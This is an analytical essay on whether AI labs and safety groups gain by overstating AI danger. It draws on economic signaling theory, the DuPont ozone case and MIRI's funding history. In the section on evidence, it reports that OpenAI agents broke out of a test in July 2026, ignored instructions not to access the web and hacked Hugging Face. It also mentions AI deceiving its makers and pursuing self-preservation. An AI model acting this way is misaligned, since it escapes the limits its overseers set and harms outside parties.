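# Do AI labs and safety groups gain by overstating danger? The accusation and the evidence

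## The accusation and what would count as evidence for it

The risk-hype accusation is that an organization states the danger from AI as greater than it believes, or greater than its evidence supports, because it gains by doing so. Critics direct it at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also direct it at safety groups, nonprofits that research or campaign on severe AI risk and do not sell AI models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest. The danger at issue is usually human extinction. People in the field often give a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

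Critics say that warnings bring in money, attention and favorable regulation. They argue that investors will pay a great deal for a machine powerful enough to end civilization. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (The Batch, October 2024) that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology "to gin up investor interest". For safety groups, the money comes from donations. *The Other AIs* (The Contrarian, September 2026) extended the charge to think tanks in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. It counted MIRI among the think tanks that have taken many millions from Silicon Valley.

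Ng wrote that overstating danger is an easy way for a company to get attention and look relevant. That attention can also hurt the company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that the labs were "in full panic" over a public that dislikes AI and despises data centers.

The regulatory gain is the most specific of the three. Regulatory capture means regulation that serves the regulated firms instead of the public, and requiring a licence to train large models could have that effect. An AI researcher wrote in The Conversation in 2023 that competitors could replicate nearly everything in ChatGPT from published research, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had meanwhile suggested government licences for trusted developers. Emad Mostaque, who ran the rival firm Stability AI, called such licences "a kinda moat". Ng added that people outside the labs could also gain,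 though less, by persuading lawmakers to impose compliance duties and then selling help with compliance.

### From criti-hype to the autumn of 2026

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes him describing it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The term describes critics who believe the sellers' claims and then worry about them, and it can apply to critics who are sincere and gain nothing. Vice later applied the idea to AI doom in a podcast with Vinsel, and by then suspicion had shifted from the critics to the sellers.

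That shift belongs mostly to 2023. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, replied in Undark that "Doomsaying is great marketing", though he thought most of the signers were genuinely concerned. In June the investor Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he divided the alarmed into "Baptists", the missionaries of a moral panic, and "Bootleggers", who take advantage of it. (The names recall American Prohibition, when preachers campaigned against alcohol and smugglers profited from the ban.)

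Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the regulatory charge in October 2023. According to Business Insider, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE reported that in the same interview he called licensing proposals "colossally dumb" but supported "thoughtful regulation". LeCun, who had recommended Vinsel's essay that February, wrote in a post on 29 October, reproduced by DailyAI, that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He wrote that the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were instead "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made much the same charge against Anthropic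 in 2025.

A larger wave of accusations came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Richard Seymour, answering them in Jacobin, does not doubt that the two men believe what they say. He objects that if the danger is that large, conscientious people must build the technology before someone worse does. "The risk is the justification", he writes. Seymour had called the whole thing "a PR game" in a post on X about the same events, quoted in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026). An essay in Prospect that autumn said the industry had cultivated a myth of its own genius so successfully that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". In October, Michael Serazio, who teaches communication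 at Boston College, argued in *Fortune* that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that the doomsday talk helps to sell AI, "intentional or not" (Serazio, 2026, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*).

These critics share a suspicion but contradict one another on regulation. Andreessen, Ng and LeCun fear that talk of extinction will produce rules so heavy that only the incumbents can bear them. Calo thinks it will produce regulation that is too light, consisting of white papers and workshops that cost the firms little. Seymour holds that unfounded threats divert both opposition and regulation, according to a summary in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026). Under the licensing theory, the labs should lobby for burdens their smaller rivals cannot meet, whereas under the diversion theory they should welcome vague rules about the far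 future and fight expensive ones now. Calo mentions that Altman, who signed the extinction statement, had warned the European Union that OpenAI might leave if its regulations became too burdensome. That fits the diversion theory and counts somewhat against the licensing theory.

### Four things that people call hype

Someone who says that a lab "hypes" danger may mean that its leaders are lying, that they have talked themselves into a profitable belief, that they choose which true things to mention, or that the industry has hired and promoted people who were already afraid. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

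A speaker lies if she tells the public that a danger is larger than she privately thinks it is. Critics allege this less often than their headlines suggest. The word "lying" appears in the summary at the top of Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023), but not in the Ng remarks that the outlet quoted. The best evidence of lying would be an internal message in which an executive gives a much lower estimate of the danger than she gives in public, or plans a warning as publicity. Private letters that match her public estimate would count against the accusation, especially if she wrote them before she had anything to sell.

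Costly signals would also count as evidence. These are statements or acts that indicate what a person believes because someone who believed otherwise would have too much to lose by them. Resigning and giving up shares is a candidate. A prospectus may be another. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file one, the S-1, with the securities regulator, and is legally liable for material misstatements in it. An interview is mostly cheap talk, which means the speaker loses nothing by saying it, so it reveals little unless speaker and listener share interests.

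Self-serving belief is harder to detect than lying, because the believer says the same thing in private as in public. Ng says he has watched people begin with mild statements, get attention or praise, and grow more alarmist, until the wish to stay consistent with what they have already said keeps them going. An investigator would check whether a researcher's p(doom) rose after she joined a company that gained from high numbers, and whether people who know as much but have no stake give lower ones. If someone held a view long before it benefited her, or kept it after it began to hurt her, that is evidence against self-serving belief. When Coxon assured his readers that "This is not a marketing stunt", he answered the charge of lying but not the charge of self-serving belief.

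Calo's main argument in Undark is about selective emphasis, which is possible even if every statement may be sincere and correct. AI already does harm through biased outputs, surveillance, lost jobs and energy use, and fixing these problems takes much more staff and money than talking about a hypothetical catastrophe. One reader objected that perhaps the signers want people to believe in the danger "because they believe it", but Calo had granted that; his point was about their choice of subject. His theory would gain support if labs spoke loudly about extinction and stayed quiet about harms that their customers or regulators could make them pay for. The evidence since then is mixed. By April 2026, according to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, chief executives had largely stopped talking about extinction and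 were warning about unemployment and cyberattacks instead. Job losses are among the harms that Calo's theory predicts the firms would prefer not to discuss. Olson still saw a sales pitch in the new warnings, which suggests that a loose version of the accusation can easily fit whatever the labs say.

Selection effects are another possibility. They arise from whom organizations hire, whom donors fund and whom journalists call, without anyone changing what they say. The Contrarian comes close to this argument when it grants that AI doom has many true believers and then asks why their view became the industry standard. The linguist Emily Bender similarly complains in Prospect that journalists treat people from the industry with wide-eyed credulity and put critics in a "sceptics box". Testing for selection requires asking people who were not selected for their fear, such as a broad sample of researchers,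 and seeing whether their estimates are much lower. A gap would not by itself show that anyone gains, because people who worry about AI take jobs in AI safety for the same reason that people who worry about cancer go into oncology.

Phillips points out that many of those who call for precaution are academics, officials and whistleblowers with no product to sell, which is some evidence against both self-serving belief and selection. He names Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and Britain's AI Security Institute. These examples are good ones for severe risk in general but weaker for extinction, because Bailey's warning was about banks' infrastructure, and Phillips says one can take the dangers seriously without finding extinction especially plausible.

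### Overstated compared with what?

A claim can exceed what the speaker believes, or it can exceed what the evidence supports. If Hubinger believes his figure of more than 10 percent, he isn't exaggerating in the first sense, but the figure may still be far too high, or too low, given the evidence. Documents can sometimes show whether a speaker believes a claim, but judging whether the evidence supports it requires forming a view on the danger itself.

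Seymour accepts this burden, since he has conceded good faith. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He accepts "goals" as shorthand for regularities in the model's output, but says the stories of catastrophe treat this shorthand as a real cause that can generate further goals, such as self-preservation. If he is right, the warnings are inflated even if they are sincere. The obvious reply is that a system can do damage through regularities in its output whether or not anyone calls them goals.

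Both sides cite the same incident as evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* says about 1,200 agents were involved and treats the incident as a sign that the danger is real. According to Internazionale's summary, Seymour argues that OpenAI had given the programs tools and loosened their restrictions, and that they did what it had set them up to do. Phillips reports that the agents violated explicit instructions not to access the web, which is hard to reconcile with Seymour's account. The incident doesn't establish a probability of extinction, but judging whether the danger is overstated depends on facts of this kind.

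Labs work with unreleased models for weeks before the public sees them, as Axios points out, so a warning may seem inflated to outsiders and reasonable to insiders. This secrecy shields a lab from scrutiny whether or not it is honest. When Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, Olson called the company's evidence "unsettling" but conceded that the warning was difficult to judge without any insight into the model.

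### Grave and solvable, or grave and hopeless

A high p(doom) combines two opinions that differ in how much they benefit the speaker. Pessimism about danger is the view that advanced AI is likely to cause great harm, and pessimism about solutions is the view that the available work, including the speaker's own, is unlikely to prevent it.

Raising money to address a grave danger is easier when the team seems able to solve the problem. Donors who hear that the team expects to fail have a reason to give elsewhere. So the simple accusation that safety groups profit from alarm doesn't easily explain why MIRI's founder announced in 2022 that the group's own work would probably not succeed. A modified version might, because candor can also attract donors, and a group that despairs of a technical fix can raise money for a political one, such as a ban.

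Labs gain even less from pessimism about solutions, because a company that thought nobody could make its product safe would struggle to explain why it was building it. Ng's imaginary executive makes the pitch that does help sales: rivals' products are dangerous, but "mine will be safe!" Olson noticed that the labs' warnings had become more "solution-oriented" by 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos together with Project Glasswing, a partnership to secure software against it, and OpenAI accompanied its talk of lost jobs with a 13-page plan for industrial policy. A sincere and competent company would also try to offer remedies with its warnings, so offering them doesn't prove the accusation on its own. Cases in which a lab or safety group stated a danger but had no remedy to offer are more informative.

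### What a motive can show

Even if every critic is right about the incentives, it would not follow that AI is safe. A reader commenting on deBoer's *AI, Ozymandias*, which explains belief in AI utopia and apocalypse partly by psychological need, called this mistake Bulverism. The term is C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why an opponent believes something instead of showing that it is false. The reader pointed out that anyone can invent such an explanation in five minutes for any belief, including a true one.

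A speaker's motives matter when the listener is relying on his word. Suppose a listener thinks a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance, then hears a warning from someone who would give it nine times in ten if the danger were real and one time in ten if it were not. By Bayes' rule, she should now think the chance is 50 percent. If she learns that the speaker gains from alarm and would have given the warning nine times in ten in either case, she should go back to 10 percent. She has no reason to go lower, because a warning that was equally likely either way is not evidence against the danger. If the speaker also gives her an argument or test results, she can check those without knowing whether he gains from alarm.

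The same discount applies to people who play the danger down. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast from that firm, he argued for leaving the future of AI to the free market. LeCun was working for Meta when he complained of regulatory capture, and Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI guy* interpreted his remarks as a plea to leave his employer alone. Satya Nadella, whose company Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Ng at least declared his attachment to open source in the letter where he listed the incentives of people who warn of danger. He also wrote that the motives behind any particular person's actions are "hard to guess", and that he prefers to argue about a policy's effects.

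## What economic theory predicts about who gains from warnings

Economists who study communication assume, as Ng does, that motives are hard to guess. They ask what a person with a given belief and a given amount to gain would say, and whether someone with a different belief would say the same. If both would issue the same warning, a listener learns nothing from it about which belief the speaker holds.

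### When a warning tells the listener something

The standard account of costly signals comes from the labor market. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant is, and any applicant can claim to be productive. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when education could show employers which applicants are more productive. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Education of level y costs the first group y and the second group y/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold and 1 to everyone else.

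Suppose the threshold is 1.5. A less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 she would get without studying, so she doesn't study. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she does. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is then correct, even though nobody in the example learns anything useful. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same effect. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart.

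Making a sacrifice to give a warning therefore proves little unless the sacrifice is greater for people who don't mean it. A sincere researcher and a publicity-seeker who resign in protest may give up the same shares, but the sincere one also escapes work that she thinks could kill people. Spence counts such psychological effects along with money. If fame or a book contract makes up for the lost shares, the resignation is less informative, because the publicity-seeker then has reason to resign too.

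Suppose that, of 200 people who might warn about AI, 100 are sincere and 100 would give a warning they don't believe. Sincere people warn 90 percent of the time. If people benefit from warning, 80 percent of the insincere people might do it too. The public then hears 90 sincere warnings and 80 insincere ones, so the chance that any one of them is sincere is 90/170, or 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent the public started with. If warning requires a sacrifice and only 10 percent of the insincere people do it, the public hears 90 sincere warnings and 10 insincere ones, and the chance rises to 90 percent. But if the sacrifice deters both groups equally, cutting the original 90 and 80 warnings in half to 45 and 40, the chance is still 53 percent.

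Concern for reputation can give people some reason to be accurate even when exaggerating is easy. Spence limited his model to people who enter the market rarely, and remarked that someone who expects to return may report accurately now to be believed later. The heads of labs and safety groups speak in public year after year, so they have this reason to be careful. The reason is weaker for forecasts of extinction, since nobody can check them in time to punish a false alarm. A warning that a model can break into computer networks is much easier to check.

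### Talk that costs nothing

Most warnings are only words, like the messages in the model from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In that model, a well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth is in.

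In a simple model, only a lab knows the true chance of catastrophe, which is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100 percent. The lab wants the public to believe a figure 10 points too high, and the public knows this. The lab can't credibly report an exact number, because it would add 10 points, the public would subtract them, and the lab would then add 20. But it can credibly say "low" if the truth is below 30 percent and "high" if it is above, which the public takes to mean about 15 and 65 percent. When the truth is exactly 30 percent, the lab wants the public to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so the lab gains nothing by moving the boundary. If the lab wanted to add 25 points or more, the public should ignore even this message.

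Crawford and Sobel showed that cheap talk becomes more informative as the speaker's and listener's preferences become more alike. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* (2024), a speaker and listener who want the same thing can communicate everything, while talk between people with exactly opposed interests conveys nothing. A lab is harder to place because it has several audiences. Overstating the danger may impress investors but frighten customers and voters, and all of them can read the same interview. These pressures partly cancel, so the direction of a lab's bias isn't obvious.

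*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to statements that listeners can verify. With verifiable statements, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A prospectus falls in between, because lying in it is possible but risky. A test that outsiders can repeat is close to the verifiable end, but a company can still choose which tests to publish, which is the selective emphasis that Calo complained of.

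### Bootleggers and Baptists

A speaker can also gain from how governments respond to a warning. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalled joining a federal office in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He found that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them. He compared such rules to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists and bootleggers both support these laws, the bootleggers because their competitors are shut that day. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

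Andreessen used these names in 2023 to discredit people who warn about AI, but in Yandle's theory the Baptists can be sincere and right about the harm alcohol does. The bootleggers don't need to preach, because the Baptists do it for them. An AI company in the same position could stay silent and let safety groups make the case for regulation, so the theory doesn't explain why the heads of labs signed a statement about extinction themselves.

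Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. A former official who applied it to several administrations concluded in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that the phenomenon is universal. If so, finding both bootleggers and Baptists behind an AI bill is weak evidence of anything, because both support most bills.

The comparison is also flawed because a bootlegger profits from a closing law by ignoring it while other people's shops shut, but a frontier lab would have to follow a licensing law. The lab would gain only if the law hurt its competitors more than it hurt the lab.

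### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a company can gain by raising its rivals' costs. A company that starts a price war loses money now and hopes to recover it after its rivals have gone. If it can raise their costs instead, they cut their output at once, and it can charge more or take their customers without losing money first, even if the rivals stay in business. Salop and Scheffman mention government regulation as one way to do this, and note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

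Suppose, again with invented figures, that a law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $20 million a year on tests and audits. That is 0.03 percent of revenue for a lab with revenue of $65 billion, but 20 percent for a startup with revenue of $100 million, which may be more than the startup's entire profit. A flat requirement like this is the kind that weighs most on small firms. Yandle noticed that regulators like simple, uniform rules of this kind because they are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong.

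Legislators can remove the advantage by exempting small firms. If the law applies only above $200 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing while the big lab still pays $20 million, so the law slightly favors the startup. The lab keeps an advantage over firms just above the threshold, since a company with $250 million in revenue would pay 8 percent of it. Whom an actual AI bill could protect therefore depends a good deal on its threshold.

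An incumbent also has costs of its own. Salop and Scheffman's condition is that the rule must raise the price at which the dominant firm can sell its existing output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. If the rule leaves total demand unchanged, the condition is:

ΔMC / [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × s)] > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises, ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases, and s measures how strongly rivals expand their output. With a market share of one half and both ε and s equal to 1, the left side is a third of ΔMC. A rule that adds $3 to the rivals' cost per unit then lets the dominant firm charge only $1 more, so the firm gains only if its own average cost rises by less than $1. With a share of 90 percent,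 the price rises by just an eleventh of the rivals' extra cost, because the rivals are too small to affect it much. If customers would leave rather than pay any more, the price does not rise.

This formula applies to costs that grow with output. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on such variable costs. The $20 million bill is a fixed cost. It doesn't make serving one more customer more expensive, so a startup that survives it has little reason to raise its prices. The big lab gains mainly if the bill drives startups out or stops new ones from entering.

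Suppose it does, and each dollar of revenue brings 20 cents of profit. If the startup closes and all its customers move to the big lab, the lab gains $20 million in profit, exactly enough to cover its own compliance bill. If the law also delays new models long enough to cost the lab 1 percent of its annual sales, the lab loses another $130 million. It would then need all the customers of seven and a half such startups to break even. On these figures, a lab that cared only about profit might tolerate a law that required paperwork, but it would fight one that made it wait for permission to release a model.

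### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont came to support limits on its own product. It was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile it stressed the scientific uncertainty and warned that the industries involved contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy.

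Consumers, and then the US government, turned against CFCs in spray cans anyway, which left manufacturers with too much capacity and poor profits. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider restrictions in 1980, DuPont helped organize a trade association to resist them. New scientific reports then gave lower estimates of ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulating, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

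British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The following year, DuPont's scientists found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested, and the company announced support for international limits. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut. DuPont still opposed deeper cuts. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that scientific evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the critical case study *Du Pont*. Later that month a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont called for a total phase-out. The Los Angeles Times called this "a dramatic reversal" in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

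Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the change largely to profit. By then DuPont earned little from the most common CFCs, but it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay those prices while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Maxwell and Briscoe also give weight to the political shock of the ozone hole and to DuPont's fear of stricter American rules that would not apply to its European competitors.

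DuPont said it had followed the science, and one of its officials testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the phase-out during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe answer that the company had already settled its direction in 1986. If so, the lack of discussion that week is weak evidence that money didn't influence the decision.

Some facts in Smith (1998), a study of the company's ethics, don't fit well with the simple explanation that DuPont acted for profit. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of its sales. The CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, so expiring patents cannot explain why DuPont backed the treaty. Until 1988 it spent less than half the company's average share of sales on research into substitutes, although a firm planning to capture a new market would be expected to spend more. It also kept its CFC prices steady after the treaty restricted supply,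 even though MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* reports that executives had expected limits to raise prices and profits. Smith nevertheless concludes that DuPont put its shareholders first, since steady prices would keep customers who might later buy the substitutes. That may be right, but higher prices would have supported the same conclusion, so the steady prices are weak evidence for it.

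Historians also disagree about whether DuPont had a substitute for CFCs to sell before the political decision to cut them. Ted Parson, who wrote a book on the ozone negotiations, says the advances that proved substitutes viable came after that decision, and that the threat of regulation prompted them. Roger Pielke Jr. objects in *lost in ozone again* (2011) that DuPont had identified the leading substitute by 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. He thinks economic opportunity influenced the company more than science did.

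Much of the disagreement in that exchange is about the difference between knowing how to make a chemical and producing it commercially. As one reader remarked, "there is a difference between a chemist and a chemical engineer". DuPont (1986) stated that neither the market nor regulation had given it incentives to commercialize substitutes, and that with such incentives it could introduce them in volume in about five years. So it probably knew which chemicals it would sell but had no business in them until governments acted. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, records that DuPont revived its research in 1986 and spent more than $30 million on it in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

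The profits came with setbacks. Congress taxed the windfall from restricted CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them.

Someone who dismissed the ozone hole in 1987 because DuPont stood to gain from a treaty would have been partly right about DuPont but wrong about ozone. The case is also a poor model for exaggeration. Until 1986 DuPont had an interest in playing the danger down, and did so, while the people who first raised the alarm had no substitute to sell. The case is still relevant to AI because DuPont's emphasis changed with its interests. The company stressed uncertainty while it was defending CFCs and the risks of delay once it was selling their replacements. Unlike DuPont, a frontier lab has no replacement to sell and can only offer a version of the same product that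 it says is safer.

### What a charity gains from

A safety group has no competitors whose costs it could raise, but it needs donations. A donor who thinks about results will ask how bad the problem is and how much her gift would change it. Suppose she believes that catastrophe has a 10 percent chance and that a group's work could cut that chance by a tenth. She is paying for a reduction of 1 percentage point. If the group persuades her that the chance is 50 percent, and she still expects its work to cut that chance by a tenth, the reduction is 5 points. If the group persuades her that the chance is 95 percent because every known approach is failing, she may expect the work to cut it by only a hundredth, and the reduction is back to about 1 point.

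The most rewarding message in this example therefore combines a grave danger with a believable remedy. Psychologists have tested a similar combination in experiments on fear appeals. A group can gain even more by being pessimistic about everyone else's work and optimistic about its own, much like Ng's imaginary executive whose product alone is safe.

Donors differ, though. A group that despairs in public may lose most of its donors but keep a few who already agree with it and would pay a great deal for a small chance of success. If those few are rich enough, the group can raise more money by despairing. Crawford and Sobel's result also applies here. A group and its donors both want to prevent the catastrophe, so the donors can learn something from what the group tells them. But the group also has salaries to pay, and it would usually like donors to give more than they would if they knew everything.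 A foundation with expert staff can examine the group's work and rely less on its word.

### Predictions that separate strategic from sincere warnings

A strategic speaker chooses warnings that benefit her, while a sincere speaker says what she believes. Someone who has convinced herself of a belief that benefits her looks sincere on some of the tests below and strategic on others.

- A strategic speaker's private estimates are lower than her public ones. This test can only detect lying.
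- Strategic warnings grow louder when the speaker begins to gain from them and fade when they become expensive. Self-serving belief should follow the gain too, perhaps more slowly.
- If a company adjusts its message to each audience, investors will hear that the product is powerful, customers that it is safe, and regulators whichever is more useful that year. A sincere company's statements should agree with one another and with its prospectus. Lawyers have their own reasons to list every conceivable risk, so a frightening prospectus alone is modest evidence.
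- A lab that believes its warnings will sometimes delay or withhold a product that it could have sold. A strategic lab will warn and release on schedule, or hold back only what it had no capacity to sell.
- A lab that uses danger to hurt its rivals should favor fixed burdens, oppose exemptions for small firms, and resist anything that delays its own releases. Support for rules that fall mainly on the largest labs counts against this. Opposition to binding rules of every kind fits Calo's diversion theory better.
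- Strategic speakers attach their warnings to a remedy that they sell or run, and seldom recommend somebody else's.
- A safety group that chooses its words to raise money should describe a grave danger and speak hopefully of its own work, and it should soften its despair if donations fall. If it goes on saying that its work will probably fail while its income shrinks, fundraising is a poor explanation. If its income grows, both explanations remain possible.
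- If gain explains the warnings, equally knowledgeable people with no stake should give much lower estimates, unless they took their views from those who have one.

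## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute after "death with dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that MIRI had not solved the problem it existed to solve, that nobody else was going to solve it in time, and that humanity would probably not survive. A safety group that chose its words to raise money would speak more hopefully of its own work. MIRI publishes a good deal about its income and spending, so outsiders can look for signs that the group lost or gained money because of his candor.

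### Research and money before 2022

Yudkowsky started the group in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's own history, they at first assumed that an intelligence greater than ours would also be more moral, so they wanted one built as soon as possible. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the group turned to alignment, the problem of building an AI that reliably does what its makers intend.

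From about 2006 to 2012, the institute mainly built communities of people interested in such problems. In 2013, the year it took its present name, it began to focus on "agent foundations", a largely mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a new program that involved more engineering, and kept most of that work private.

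MIRI's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that distributes mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it had doubts from the start and gave only $500,000 in 2016, because it was not convinced that MIRI's approach was worth more than other AI safety research and found the technical quality hard to judge. By 2016 Yudkowsky had been worried about AI for thirteen years, so it is hard to argue that the prospect of Open Philanthropy's money prompted his concern.

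The grants grew anyway, starting with $3.75 million over three years from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, lists another $2.65 million over two years from 2019. The largest grant, $7.7 million over two years, came in 2020. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records $6.24 million of it, and the rest came from Ben Delo, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI (2020) expected this grant and the remainder of the previous one to cover about 60 percent of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. The four grants total $14.6 million, nearly all of the "over $14.7 million" that Open Philanthropy had given by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on MIRI.

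By the end of 2020 the research had gone badly. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not tell whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. MIRI's leaders also remained pessimistic about most other people's proposals. Some staff left because the work that suited them was ending. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter, saying it would make its case to donors when its plans were "more solid".

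Five months later, MIRI received the largest gift in its history. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million, on the condition that it spend no more than $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and keep the last $5.6 million for 2025. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, then unexpectedly gave another $4.4 million. Both had given before, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The investor had given about $1 million in 2017, and Buterin more than $1 million in all. MIRI's admission of failure had evidently not driven these two away, but they were longtime supporters giving during a cryptocurrency boom, so their gifts are poor evidence of how a stranger would have reacted.

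### The forecast and the arithmetic of dignity

Yudkowsky published his 2022 post on LessWrong, a web forum he founded. He thought it was obvious by then that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard. He dismissed other people's work along with MIRI's. He wrote that Paul Christiano's complicated alignment schemes had no chance of working in real life. He thought Chris Olah's research into what goes on inside neural networks might at best let someone at DeepMind give a speculative warning that a system was planning to deceive its makers. Managers would go ahead anyway, because the warning was uncertain and competitors were close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

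People who believe this may find it hard to go on working, since doubling a chance of almost nothing still leaves almost nothing. Yudkowsky suggested that they stop aiming at survival and try to help humanity "die with dignity", and he gave the word a technical definition. Dignity is a gain in humanity's log-odds of survival. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a chance of 0.1 percent is odds of 1 to 999, and a chance of 0.2 percent is odds of 1 to 499. The gain, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the new odds and the old:

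log₂[(1/499) / (1/999)] = log₂(2.002) ≈ 1 bit

Raising the chance of survival from 50 percent to 67 percent is also one bit, because it doubles the odds from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1. On this scale, a researcher who doubles a tiny chance has done just as much. Ten doublings of the odds, starting at a 0.1 percent chance, would bring the chance of survival to just over half. Yudkowsky granted that enough dignity would mean not dying at all, but he told his readers not to get their hopes up.

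A donor who counts lives instead of bits might also keep giving. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent saves eight million lives on average, an enormous return on almost any budget. Even Yudkowsky's degree of pessimism therefore gives her no reason to stop, provided she believes the work doubles the chance. She could easily doubt that, and the post gave her some reason to, because he thought most clever plans in this field would have no effect.

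Yudkowsky spent much of the post warning against desperate schemes. He imagined someone who reasons that if his plan can't work, everybody is dead anyway, so he may as well assume that it can. Yudkowsky replied that people who do this once do it again whenever they meet an unpleasant fact. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each with a 10 percent chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.1 percent chance of existing. He also thought that people who break moral rules to save the world almost always fail to save it, and damage the reputation and trust that others would need if an unexpected chance appeared.

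One of Yudkowsky's imaginary questioners proposes telling supporters that there is more hope than there is, to collect resources from them. Yudkowsky refuses because if good people lied, nobody could learn anything from what they say, and they could no longer coordinate with one another. He assumes that a group in MIRI's position would raise money by exaggerating hope, whereas the risk-hype accusation is that such groups gain by exaggerating danger. His refusal is weak evidence of honesty, since anyone can write that he would never lie, but his assumption about what raises money agrees with the economic theory of donations.

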